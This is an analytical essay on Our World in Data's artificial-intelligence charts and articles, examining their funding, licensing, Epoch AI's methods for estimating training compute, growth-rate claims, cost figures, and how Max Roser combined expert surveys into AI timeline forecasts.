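# Our World in Data's AI Pages: What They Show, How They Are Reused and Where They Mislead

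## What Our World in Data publishes about AI

Our World in Data is a free, non-profit website that presents research data in charts and short articles for the general public. Max Roser started it in 2011 and still edits it. According to the site, he is also a professor of practice at the University of Oxford. The site has over 14,000 interactive charts on more than 120 topics, from poverty to armed conflict, according to its *About* page. Its staff work mainly with data that other people have gathered. They take figures from obscure databases, paywalled sources and jargon-filled academic papers and restate them so that non-specialists can understand and use them, which is known as distillation.

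Researchers at Oxford contribute the scientific content of Our World in Data, and a charity called Global Change Data Lab owns, publishes and maintains the website and its tools. Hetan Shah, who runs the British Academy, chairs the charity's board. The other trustees on the site's *Board of Trustees* page come mostly from statistics, journalism and development economics. Andrew Dilnot used to chair the UK Statistics Authority, and he and Michael Blastland created *More or Less*, a BBC radio programme about numbers. None of the five trustees lists any work on AI.

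Our World in Data's topic page *Artificial Intelligence* is by Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Roser. They open by arguing that AI will probably grow more powerful, that its possible benefits and harms are both unusually large, and that a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers currently decides how people will build and use it. They want to "help change this status quo and support a broader societal engagement". This is a mild position, and the charity also has a legal duty to publish "objective, impartial research". The two are compatible as long as someone who thinks AI is overrated would have drawn the same charts from the same data.

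### The charts and articles

In mid-2026 Our World in Data listed more than 50 charts on AI. They fall roughly into these kinds:

| Kind | What the charts track |
|---|---|
| Inputs to models | Computation, parameters and training data of well-known models; hardware and energy cost of training; chip performance per dollar |
| Test scores | AI scores relative to human performance; share of problems solved on FrontierMath, a mathematics test; accuracy of protein structure predictions; chess ratings |
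| Investment and industry | Funding for private AI companies; revenue of the chip firms Nvidia and TSMC; US spending on data centre construction |
| Adoption | Share of companies and of software developers using AI; AI jobs among all job postings; distance people travel in California's driverless taxis |
| Public opinion | Expected effect of AI on society over 20 years; safety of self-driving cars; Americans' worry about automation at work |
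| Research and law | Publications, patents, conference attendance, AI-related laws, reported incidents |

About 20 of the titles, the largest group, describe the models themselves, and most of those charts use data from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. The other charts draw on more varied sources, some of them with a stake in the subject. Our World in Data's *Share of companies using artificial intelligence technology* (2026) uses a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which the team took from a yearly compilation called the AI Index. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) uses numbers from Microsoft, which sells AI products. The team copied the world figure from Microsoft's report and warns that it can't be reproduced by averaging the country figures, because some countries' values are regional estimates.

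The team writes text of different lengths to accompany the charts. "Data insights" are the shortest regular format and take a minute or two to read. The team also publishes notices when it updates data. In one of them, Our World in Data (2026) announced new results for two polls by the British firm YouGov. The first covers whether working Americans fear automation of their jobs, with answers from January 2021 to January 2026. The second covers whether Americans think robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

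The longer articles are few. The topic page has six:

- December 6, 2022: *The brief history of artificial intelligence*
- December 15, 2022: *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, a plea for people outside the industry to become informed and engaged
- February 7, 2023: *AI timelines*, Roser's account of when experts expect human-level AI
- February 22, 2023: *Technology over the long run*
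- March 29, 2023: *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources ...*, on the growth of investment in AI
- January 20, 2025: *Scaling up*, on how larger systems, more than scientific breakthroughs, produced recent progress

A seventh, Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), appeared on July 20, 2026 and puts data centres at around 1.5% of the world's electricity use. Five of the seven were published within less than four months in the winter of 2022–23, but Our World in Data has kept updating the charts beside them.

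Our World in Data does some upkeep on the articles, but this depends on the data its suppliers continue to provide. In August 2024 it revised the investment article because a source had stopped updating its figures for the share of computer science PhDs who specialise in AI. The replacement chart shows the total number of AI PhD graduates, which can rise while the share stays flat. The team notes the change at the foot of the article.

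### Terms a reader needs

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Multiplying 2.5 by 4.1 takes one FLOP, and adding 3 to the result takes another. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips for ten days (864,000 seconds), and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed the total is 10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 864,000 = 8.64 × 10²³ FLOP. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so at 40% of full speed the total is about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 350 million petaFLOP (one petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP).

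*Parameters* are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The straight line y = ax + b has two, a and b, and fitting the line to a scatter of points means finding good values for both. A large language model has billions of parameters.

A *benchmark* is a standard test for scoring AI systems. A model that answers 45 of 60 questions correctly scores 75%. Readers can compare scores because every model is given the same questions.

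*Doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a period t. For example, if training compute doubles every six months, it doubles six times in three years and so grows 64-fold. Conversely, a quantity that grows fourfold each year doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is six months.

Growth like this would squeeze every early model against the bottom of an ordinary chart, so charts of training compute commonly use a *logarithmic axis*, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. The gap between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ looks the same as the gap between 10²³ and 10²⁴, though the second is a thousand times larger in FLOP. Steady doubling appears as a straight line. Large differences also look small. A model with twice the compute of another is higher by only about three tenths of the distance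 between powers of ten. An error of a factor of three shifts a model's dot by about half that distance, which hardly anyone would notice.

### One chart from source to screen

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* is a scatter plot with one dot for each model. By December 2026 the team had made it a combined chart that lets readers switch between computation, parameters and training data, and choose what the colours represent. This fits the charity's reported decision in 2025 to curate its library more selectively instead of enlarging it.

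The chart draws on Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models from the 1950s to the present. Epoch's staff record each model's publication date, developer, number of parameters, training data size and training compute, and they estimate the compute when the developer has not published it. They mark a model as notable if it meets at least one of five criteria: it improved on the state of the art, was heavily cited by researchers, had over a million monthly users, has historical significance, or cost more than a million dollars to train. The chart therefore shows a selection of prominent models, not every model.

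The Our World in Data team fetched this data on November 26, 2026 and then processed it. One version of the chart colours the dots by where the compute figure came from. Epoch AI labels its figures as reported by the developer or as worked out from a count of operations, the hardware, the cost or benchmark results, and some models carry more than one label. The team reduced these labels to two colours. A model counts as reported if "reported" is among its labels, and otherwise as estimated. The estimated group includes the few models for which Epoch AI has not yet recorded a method. Two colours make the chart easy to read, but a careful count of operations gets the same colour as a guess from test scores, and that difference matters a good deal to somebody deciding how far to trust a single dot.

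Below the chart, what the site calls a data page gives the definitions in the producer's own words, the processing note, the unit and several dates. The retrieval date is a better guide to how fresh the numbers are than the "last updated" date. In early December 2026, the page gave "last updated" as March 12, 2025, although the team had retrieved the data in late November 2026. Readers can download the figures as a spreadsheet file with a file of definitions, or load them directly into a program using the team's sample code for Excel, Python, R and Stata.

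The suggested citation links to an archive copy, here dated December 2, 2026, which stays unchanged, rather than to the live chart. Anyone who cites the site should do the same, because the team revises and merges its live charts, and an old link may lead to different numbers or a different chart.

The short form of the citation is "Epoch AI (2026) – with major processing by Our World in Data". "Major processing" means that the Our World in Data team did substantial work on the supplier's data before publishing it; they use "minor processing" for lighter changes. Processing can include converting units, standardising country names, calculating new measures or rewriting descriptions. The label does not mean that anyone at Our World in Data checked Epoch AI's estimates, and readers have to check the processing note to find out which changes the team made. For the chart *Share of total electricity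 demand coming from data centers* (2026), for instance, the team divided data centre consumption by total electricity demand, using data from the International Energy Agency and from Ember, an energy research group. If a country's data centres use 30 terawatt-hours and its total demand is 600, the chart shows 5%. Any mismatch between how the sources define their terms affects that percentage.

### What the licence allows

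Our World in Data publishes its own charts, articles and data under the Creative Commons BY licence. Anyone may copy, distribute and adapt them in any medium without asking permission, including for commercial purposes, as long as they credit the source and authors.

The limit applies to third-party material, which includes most of the numbers underlying the AI pages. These stay under the original supplier's terms, and the team tells users to check those terms before passing the data on. A teacher can paste the chart of company adoption into a handout with a credit line, but republishing the survey figures behind it as a dataset may require permission, because McKinsey or the AI Index may hold the rights. In Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026), the trustees warn that data providers could also challenge the charity's own use of their data.

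The company-adoption page that Our World in Data archived in March 2026 still put code under the same open licence. The site's footer now places the source code under a custom licence and requires permission for re-use.

### Money and independence

Global Change Data Lab had an income of £4.55 million in 2025 and spent £3.16 million. The Gates Foundation gave £1.47 million and the Wellcome Trust £0.47 million, both as restricted grants, which the charity must spend on agreed purposes. The Gates money is for public health and development, and the Wellcome money is for mental health, climate change and infectious disease. None of it is for AI, so unrestricted money presumably pays for the AI pages. Of the unrestricted income, 886 individual readers gave about £278,000, and £2.21 million came from grants and larger donations whose donors the trustees do not name in their report. Our World in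 Data's funding page refers readers to the same report for details of its grants. Google is the only AI developer that appears in the accounts. Its charitable arm funded work on the United Nations' development goals, and Global Change Data Lab spent the last £158,509 of that grant in 2024.

Our World in Data and Epoch AI, its main supplier of AI data, share at least one funder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of work on AI safety, gave $300,000 to Our World in Data and $600,000 to Epoch AI in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page. Both gifts were for general support. The committee behind them chooses recipients without taking applications, and most of the others on its list work on AI. The gift to Our World in Data was about a twentieth of its yearly income. Epoch AI has received far more from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker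 formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose grants since June 2022 total almost $48 million, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The larger unrestricted gifts to Global Change Data Lab are anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether the two organisations have other donors in common.

A reader raised the general worry on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread titled *To what degree is the content on OWID decided by OWID*. The question concerned longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, rather than AI. Longview, a philanthropic group, had donated to the site, and an article on longtermism had followed. Mathieu, the site's head of data and research, replied that his team plans and decides everything it publishes, that funders never review the work, and that Longview's grant was unrestricted and dated from 2020, about two years before the article. He conceded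 that the grant and the article were not entirely disconnected "from a sociological point of view". He said Longview donated because it saw a charity that cares about the long-term future, and that the same concern led the charity to write about longtermism.

That seems about right for AI too. A general-support gift seems unlikely to distort a count of FLOP. An outlook shared by donors and staff could more easily affect which subjects get topic pages and how the introductions are written.

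Epoch AI's commercial work is more directly relevant to the charts. Epoch AI has done paid or joint projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models are among those it records, and it keeps part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It commits to disclosing industry sponsorship of its research and asks for full editorial control over what it publishes. The projects it lists with OpenAI include developing FrontierMath, the benchmark used in Our World in Data's chart of how many hard mathematics problems AI models can solve.

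## Charting computation, size, data and cost from Epoch AI's records

Epoch AI's ties to AI companies are less worrying because its staff publish their selection rules and estimation methods, and add notes on the evidence for nearly half the models in its *Records*. With some patience, a reader can trace a dot on one of Our World in Data's charts back to the calculation behind it. That means reviewing five steps: choosing the models, finding their compute, grading the estimates, fitting a trend line and wording the headline.

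### Which models get a dot

In late 2026 Epoch AI counted 1,128 of its 3,731 models as notable. The full rules, in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, are stricter than the summary on Our World in Data's page. "Highly cited" means over 5,000 citations. The cost threshold is $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million to train. That puts the threshold at at least about $4.9 million, nearly five times the $1 million that Our World in Data's readers would assume. Staff can also admit a model at their discretion. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, they prefer the one that used the most compute.

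The cost threshold and the preference for the largest version both favor models with high values on the chart's vertical axis. An expensive model qualifies on cost alone, while a cheap one needs citations, users or a record score, and the score needed rises with each new record. This selection probably accounts for some of the upward slope. Epoch AI acknowledges a related effect, that models with less compute are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. A reader can check how selection affects the slope by looking at the trend for the very largest models, which would qualify under any version of the rules.

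The inclusion rules have also changed. Epoch AI set the citation threshold at 1,000 in its 2024 trend analysis, and its list of common questions still gives that number. The 2024 growth rate and newer ones therefore cover slightly different sets of models. Coverage is also thin for early models, with only about 215 from before 2010, and for recent ones, because less prominent models can take months to appear.

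### How Epoch AI finds the compute

If a developer publishes its training compute, Epoch AI's staff copy the figure. Otherwise they prefer to count the operations. For a typical language model the rule of thumb is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

Running one example through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

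Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through 2 trillion tokens, the chunks of text it learns from. That gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The staff also estimated the total from the hardware. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of about 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the total is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9%.

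Few models have such good documentation. OpenAI said only that iGPT-L, one version of its ImageGPT model, took roughly 2,500 chip-days, so the staff had to guess the number format and how busy the chips were. For the medical model MedBERT, such missing details could change the estimate of computation fourfold. Sometimes the staff have only a budget and must estimate the chip time from that.

When even that is missing, Epoch AI's staff may use test scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how they fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models with known compute, and then read off the compute that would explain the scores of a model whose compute is unknown. The estimate comes out too high when a developer has found a better training method, because the model scores well for its compute. The staff try to limit this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency.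 They also warn researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute affects scores, because the estimates are already based on an assumed relationship between the two. Since Our World in Data uses one colour for every kind of estimate, a reader who wants to find the ones based on test scores has to download Epoch AI's own file and filter it by method.

For every dot on the chart, Epoch AI counts each operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Chips can do low-precision arithmetic faster than high-precision arithmetic, so a FLOP in a recent model may represent less work than a FLOP in an old one.

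### How far off a dot can be

Each record has a single confidence grade for compute, parameters and training data, based on whichever is least certain, usually compute. "Confident" means that the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. These ranges have been 90% intervals since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so about one value in ten will fall outside its range even if the grades are right.

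Epoch AI grades its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because its staff had to rely on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. The estimate is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing and multiplying it by 31 gives a range from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The low end is only twice the figure for GPT-3, released in 2020, and the high end is above the estimate for Grok 4.

A 31-fold error is about five doublings, which multiply a quantity by 32. At six months per doubling, that is two and a half years of trend. A speculative dot can therefore appear where a typical model from two and a half years earlier or later would be. On the December 2026 version of the chart, where each gridline marks a thousandfold increase, the same error covers only half the gap between two lines.

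The chart is fine for comparing decades but poor for ranking competing systems from the same year. A trend line through hundreds of points is more reliable than any single point because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel. They don't cancel if Epoch's staff misjudge all the secretive companies in the same direction.

Until recently Our World in Data gave readers little warning of this. In April 2026 the notes to its chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* mentioned only "some uncertainty". By December the notes below the combined chart included the three grades. Epoch AI also marks each speculative dot with a small question mark on its own version of the graph.

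### Fitting the line

On a logarithmic axis, the slope of the best-fitting line gives the growth factor per year, g. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g. In its 2024 analysis Epoch AI fitted lines to several sets of models, with quite different results (the doubling times here are converted from its growth rates):

| Models and period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
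| Models in the top ten at release, 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Top ten after a slowdown around 2018, without two AlphaGo systems | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Top ten after a slowdown around 2018, with the AlphaGo systems | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |

The AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go, used extraordinary amounts of compute for their time, so including or excluding just these two points noticeably changes the estimated growth rate for the later period. The compute used by language models grew fastest because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field, and then its growth slowed. A doubling time is hard to interpret unless it is quoted with the set of models and the period it covers.

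Growth estimates are less certain over short periods. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI's best estimate was 4.4× a year, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5× to 11.8×, a doubling time of anywhere from about three to 20 months. Reports that growth has recently sped up or slowed down therefore deserve suspicion.

The long trend passed a reasonable test. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming fourfold growth a year, the staff calculated that the largest model should have reached 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out and 4 × 10²⁵ when Google released Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Their estimates for those two models are close to this, at 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, although the GPT-4 estimate is itself speculative.

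### From growth rate to headline

According to a short Our World in Data piece republished by the website Human Progress, training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and has doubled roughly every six months since. The piece gives the example of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used 100 million times more compute than AlexNet, the model that made a breakthrough in image recognition 11 years earlier.

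The example doesn't match the headline. A 100-million-fold rise takes about 26.6 doublings, which over 11 years (132 months) means one about every five months, not six. Doubling every six months would give 22 doublings in 11 years and a rise of about 4.2 million times, so the one-month difference changes the result about 24-fold.

The five-month and six-month figures can both be right because they describe different sets of models. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was one of the largest models of its day, so a line from AlexNet to it follows the top of the field. Epoch AI also found five months for models in the top ten. The six-month figure comes from a line through all notable models, many of them much smaller. The growth rate depends on the start and end points chosen, and dividing it out like this is a quick check on any such comparison.

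Rounding adds to the confusion. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute at 4.4× a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months, under a headline of "roughly every six months". Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) repeats a figure from Stanford's AI Index, also for notable models. Over ten years, doubling every five months gives 24 doublings and doubling every six months gives 20, a 16-fold difference in projected compute. This matters to anyone who extrapolates the trend, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra did to forecast when AI might transform the world.

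### "Scaling up" and the figures since

Veronika Samborska brought these trends together in Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025). Her figures were current in January 2025 and are now history. Epoch AI's more recent ones come mostly from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the largest known training run from a separate Epoch AI summary:

| Quantity | *Scaling up*, January 2025 | Epoch AI's later figure |
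|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Doubling about every six months since 2010 | Doubling every 5.2 months since 2020, for frontier language models |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4 |
| Parameters | Doubling about every year since 2010 | No growth rate on the trends page |
| Training data | Doubling every nine to ten months since 2010 | No growth rate on the trends page |
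| Chip performance per dollar | Doubling about every 2.5 years | Doubling every 1.7 years since 2023 |

The change from six months to 5.2 months does not prove acceleration, because the newer figure covers only the largest language models and a period that starts ten years later.

Samborska's three main trends roughly agree. Training data doubles every nine to ten months, or grows about 2.4-fold a year, while parameters double every year. By the rule of thumb that compute is proportional to parameters times data, compute should then grow about 4.8-fold a year, doubling every 5.3 months. Her figure of six months is close enough, given that the database has different gaps for each quantity.

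She also makes the numbers easy to picture. The first dot on the data chart is Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. It learned its way through a maze from 40 data points. GPT-4 learned from almost 13 trillion tokens, equivalent to over 2,000 copies of the English Wikipedia.

Samborska promised that the team would update compute, data and parameters monthly. The team's chart now uses data from late November 2026, but the archived text of July 2026 still gives the largest model as 50 billion petaFLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's figure. Samborska dated that number with the phrase "as I write this article" and noted that the trend line for training data ends in October 2024. The doubling time for parameters has no such date, so a reader who sees it next to an updated chart could easily mistake it for a new result. Readers can check for this in a few seconds by comparing the article's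 date with the data's retrieval date.

### What the cost chart leaves out

Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) charts inflation-adjusted costs in 2023 dollars. The hardware cost is the value the chips lose during training, not their purchase price. If a developer's chips cost $100 million, lose a fifth of their value during the training run and use $2 million of electricity, the chart would show $22 million.

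The cost figure excludes salaries and all the experiments before the final run. Our World in Data explains in its notes that the experiments are excluded, but the line under the title incorrectly calls the figure "the cost of developing the AI system".

The cost figures come from Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. For a few leading models, they also estimated the full cost of development, including experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47–65% of that cost and energy 2–6%, which leaves roughly 30–50% for staff. Pricing the chips at cloud rental rates instead gave training cost estimates about twice as high on average.

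Growth estimates for cost vary with the period and the models, as they do for compute. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reported a rate for the largest models equivalent to 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI now gives 3.5-fold. In May 2026, Our World in Data's cost chart covered only 48 models, the newest from April 2025, and did not include Grok 4.

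### Sudden abilities

Samborska argues that scale matters partly because new abilities can appear abruptly. Her example is three-digit addition, which small language models got wrong but models above a certain size did easily. She concludes that harmful behaviour might also appear without warning, which would make it "harder to anticipate and control".

Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if all four digits are right. If larger and larger models get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, their scores are 6%, 24%, 66% and 96%. The score rises sharply in the middle even though the skill improves steadily. Partial credit would have shown the improvement before the sharp rise.

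The jump still matters despite this objection. Someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with three of its four digits correct, so for that person the model does become useful quite suddenly. But the objection weakens the argument that nobody could have predicted the change, which Samborska's worry depends on. She mentions the dispute only in an endnote, so most readers will take the abrupt leap as settled. A short clause in the main text would have prevented this.

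### Scale or know-how?

According to the subtitle of "Scaling up", recent progress has been "more about building larger systems than making scientific breakthroughs". A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI supports this, attributing about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to greater scale. Samborska doesn't cite that estimate. For this claim she cites *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. It is an odd choice, because the transformer is a good example of a breakthrough.

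In December 2026 three of her colleagues were much more cautious in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026). They divide the causes of progress into compute and "know-how", meaning better ways to design and train models. They write that outsiders don't know how much each contributed to the latest advances, because the leading companies don't publish their compute. The relative contributions affect how fast AI could improve. More compute requires chip factories, data centres and power stations, which take years to build, while know-how has no such limits and could leave governments little time to react. They compare this to the Industrial Revolution, when growth from better machines had no obvious ceiling, unlike growth from longer working hours.

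Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that about half the models are missing from the compute chart because researchers can't produce even a rough estimate, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has one. *Historical Baseline*, a set of project notes from 2026, reports an independent count of Epoch AI's file in which 521 of 1,011 notable models have a compute figure. Only two of those 521 were released in 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* already named Claude 3 and Sora as models that a chart of known compute leaves out.

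These gaps distort the most recent part of the chart. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it would be nearly ten times higher by December 2026. Either growth has slowed or the larger runs are missing, and readers can't tell which from the chart.

The two articles don't flatly contradict each other, since Samborska was describing years for which Epoch AI had more estimates. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* still described progress as "dominated by scale" in November 2026. That is a fair reading of the evidence for the years before 2025, though it is closer to an assumption for the newest models.

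Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want AI companies to be required to publish the amount of compute behind their models. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both spoke in favor of openness in September 2026. They also point out that the companies already have the numbers, which Ritchie says regulators require them to track.

Kevin Lacker objected in a comment on Ritchie's summary that companies count FLOP in different ways, so their figures wouldn't be consistent, and that a FLOP on an older chip isn't worth the same as one on a newer system. Both points are true, but Epoch AI's estimates already have the second problem, and some differences in counting are easy to correct. For example, counting a combined multiplication and addition as one operation instead of two changes the total by a factor of two at most, which is small next to a possible 31-fold error.

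Deciding what counts as training is harder. Most of the compute for the AlphaGo systems went into simulated games that produced their training data. A company that left out such compute could report less than half the true total, so a disclosure rule would have to say whether to include it.

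## Combining expert forecasts into one account of AI timelines

Max Roser's *AI timelines* (2023), published by Our World in Data, combines three surveys of AI researchers, forecasts from the website Metaculus, and Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which extrapolates the growth of training compute. Roser wanted to know whether AI researchers take human-level AI seriously or dismiss it as science fiction. He first published the article in December 2022, about two months before its current date.

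### The five sources

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses. They asked how many years it would take before AI systems could together do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance of this was 50 years, or 2068. For 90% of tasks it was 25 years, and for 50% of tasks it was 10. Roser used the 99% question because it seemed most comparable with the other surveys.

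For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, mostly in autumn 2019. Of these, 524 replied and 289 gave usable answers about human-level AI. Charlie Giattino of Our World in Data is a co-author of the paper.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research project AI Impacts ran the third survey in the summer of 2022 and reported it in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). They asked when experts expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider when it would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Of the 356 respondents in Roser's chart, half gave a date before 2061 and 90% gave one within 100 years.

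Metaculus forecasters don't need any expertise in AI, but the site tracks how accurate their forecasts are. In November 2022 they gave a 50% chance that someone would announce an artificial general intelligence by 2040. As recently as March of that year, they had given the same chance for 2058.

Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used estimates of computation rather than a survey. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs each second, combined this with several hypotheses about how much training an AI would need, and worked out when that much compute would become affordable. One of these hypotheses is that training would take as much computation as a brain performs by about age 32. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, 32 years (about a billion seconds) comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Cotra herself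 called the idea of measuring a brain in FLOP "conceptually fraught".

| Source | What has to exist | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI systems that together do 99% of paid human tasks as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Machines that together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
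| AI Impacts, 2022 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 in Roser's chart |
| Metaculus, 2022 | A general AI system that its makers have tested and announced | 2040 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Software that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2050, changed to 2040 in 2022 |

### Counting 1,128 people

Roser writes that his chart shows the forecasts of 1,128 people: 812 experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. But the chart shows only one combined forecast for the 315 Metaculus forecasters.

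The number of experts is also a little uncertain. The published sample sizes of the three surveys (164, 289 and 356) add up to 809, not 812. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also received some partial responses, which may explain the difference.

The total of 812 may count some people more than once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning, and Zhang and colleagues wrote to everyone who published there. AI Impacts then contacted everyone who had completed the Zhang survey. It would be safer to describe 812 as the number of responses, not people. Double counting hardly affects the dates, but it makes the evidence sound broader than it is.

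### How three answers become one date

Each vertical line on the chart marks the year by which one expert gives human-level AI a 50% chance of existing. Many of the experts never named such a year. In the Zhang and Grace surveys, researchers randomly assigned people to one of two question formats. With "fixed probabilities", people said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. With "fixed years", they gave the chance that the technology would exist after set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, so their 50% year has to be calculated from those answers.

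Roser credits Giattino with these calculations but does not describe the method. All three research teams, including Giattino's own, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers, and he probably did the same here. This gives a curve that rises from 0% towards 100% over time, with two numbers that control its shape and how far it stretches. A computer finds the pair that brings the curve closest to the person's three answers, and the 50% year is when the curve crosses 50%.

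Suppose someone in 2022 gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 60% within 40. The fitted curve crosses 50% after about 33 years, in 2055. This estimate is safe because it lies between two of the person's answers. If someone instead answers 5%, 10% and 20%, the curve crosses 50% more than a century from now, well beyond the 40 years the person was asked about. The late dates on the chart may therefore depend as much on the choice of curve as on what people believe.

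A gamma curve also always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a belief that human-level AI may never arrive, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2018 survey, 15 of the 164 people who finished answered the 99% question with more than 5,000 years, which the researchers took to mean "never".

Still, plotting each expert's forecast separately was a good decision, because research teams combine forecasts in different ways and a single combined date does not show how much the experts disagree. The choice of method makes little difference for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts averaged all the respondents' curves and got 2059, two years from the midpoint of Roser's chart.

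### Testing the two takeaways

Roser's first takeaway is that there is no consensus and that individual experts are uncertain too. The data support this. According to his notes, the average expert in the Zhang survey gave a 10% chance by 2035 and a 90% chance only by 2105.

The second takeaway is that most people who study the question see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years. Counted from early 2023, that means by 2073, and every date in the table is earlier. The differences in definition matter less than they seem to, because someone who sees a 50% chance of machines doing *every* task by 2061 should see at least the same chance of them doing 90% of tasks by then. If forecasts using the strictest definitions fall before 2073, those using looser ones should too.

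Only Cotra forecast transformative AI. The surveys were about what machines could do, and the 2022 respondents had to ignore adoption. Employers could take decades to use machines that are already good enough, which would delay the transformation. But AI might also transform the world well before it can do 99% of paid tasks.

"Those who study this question" is also too generous, because most of the 812 study machine learning rather than its future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which covers the 2022 survey and a larger one from 2023, reports that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans.

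### How much the wording matters

The logic about strict and loose definitions assumes that people answer consistently, and they don't. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 edition of the survey. Most respondents were asked about HLMI, when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group was asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the dates should be about the same. The combined forecasts were 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for full automation, 77 years apart.

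The question format had a smaller effect. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2054, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 2068. The two formats are logically equivalent, and researchers don't know which gives better forecasts, so they average the results.

Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. The automation group first answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which perhaps made them think harder about obstacles. Another possible reason is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisturbed. It may also be that people don't see an occupation as a bundle of tasks.

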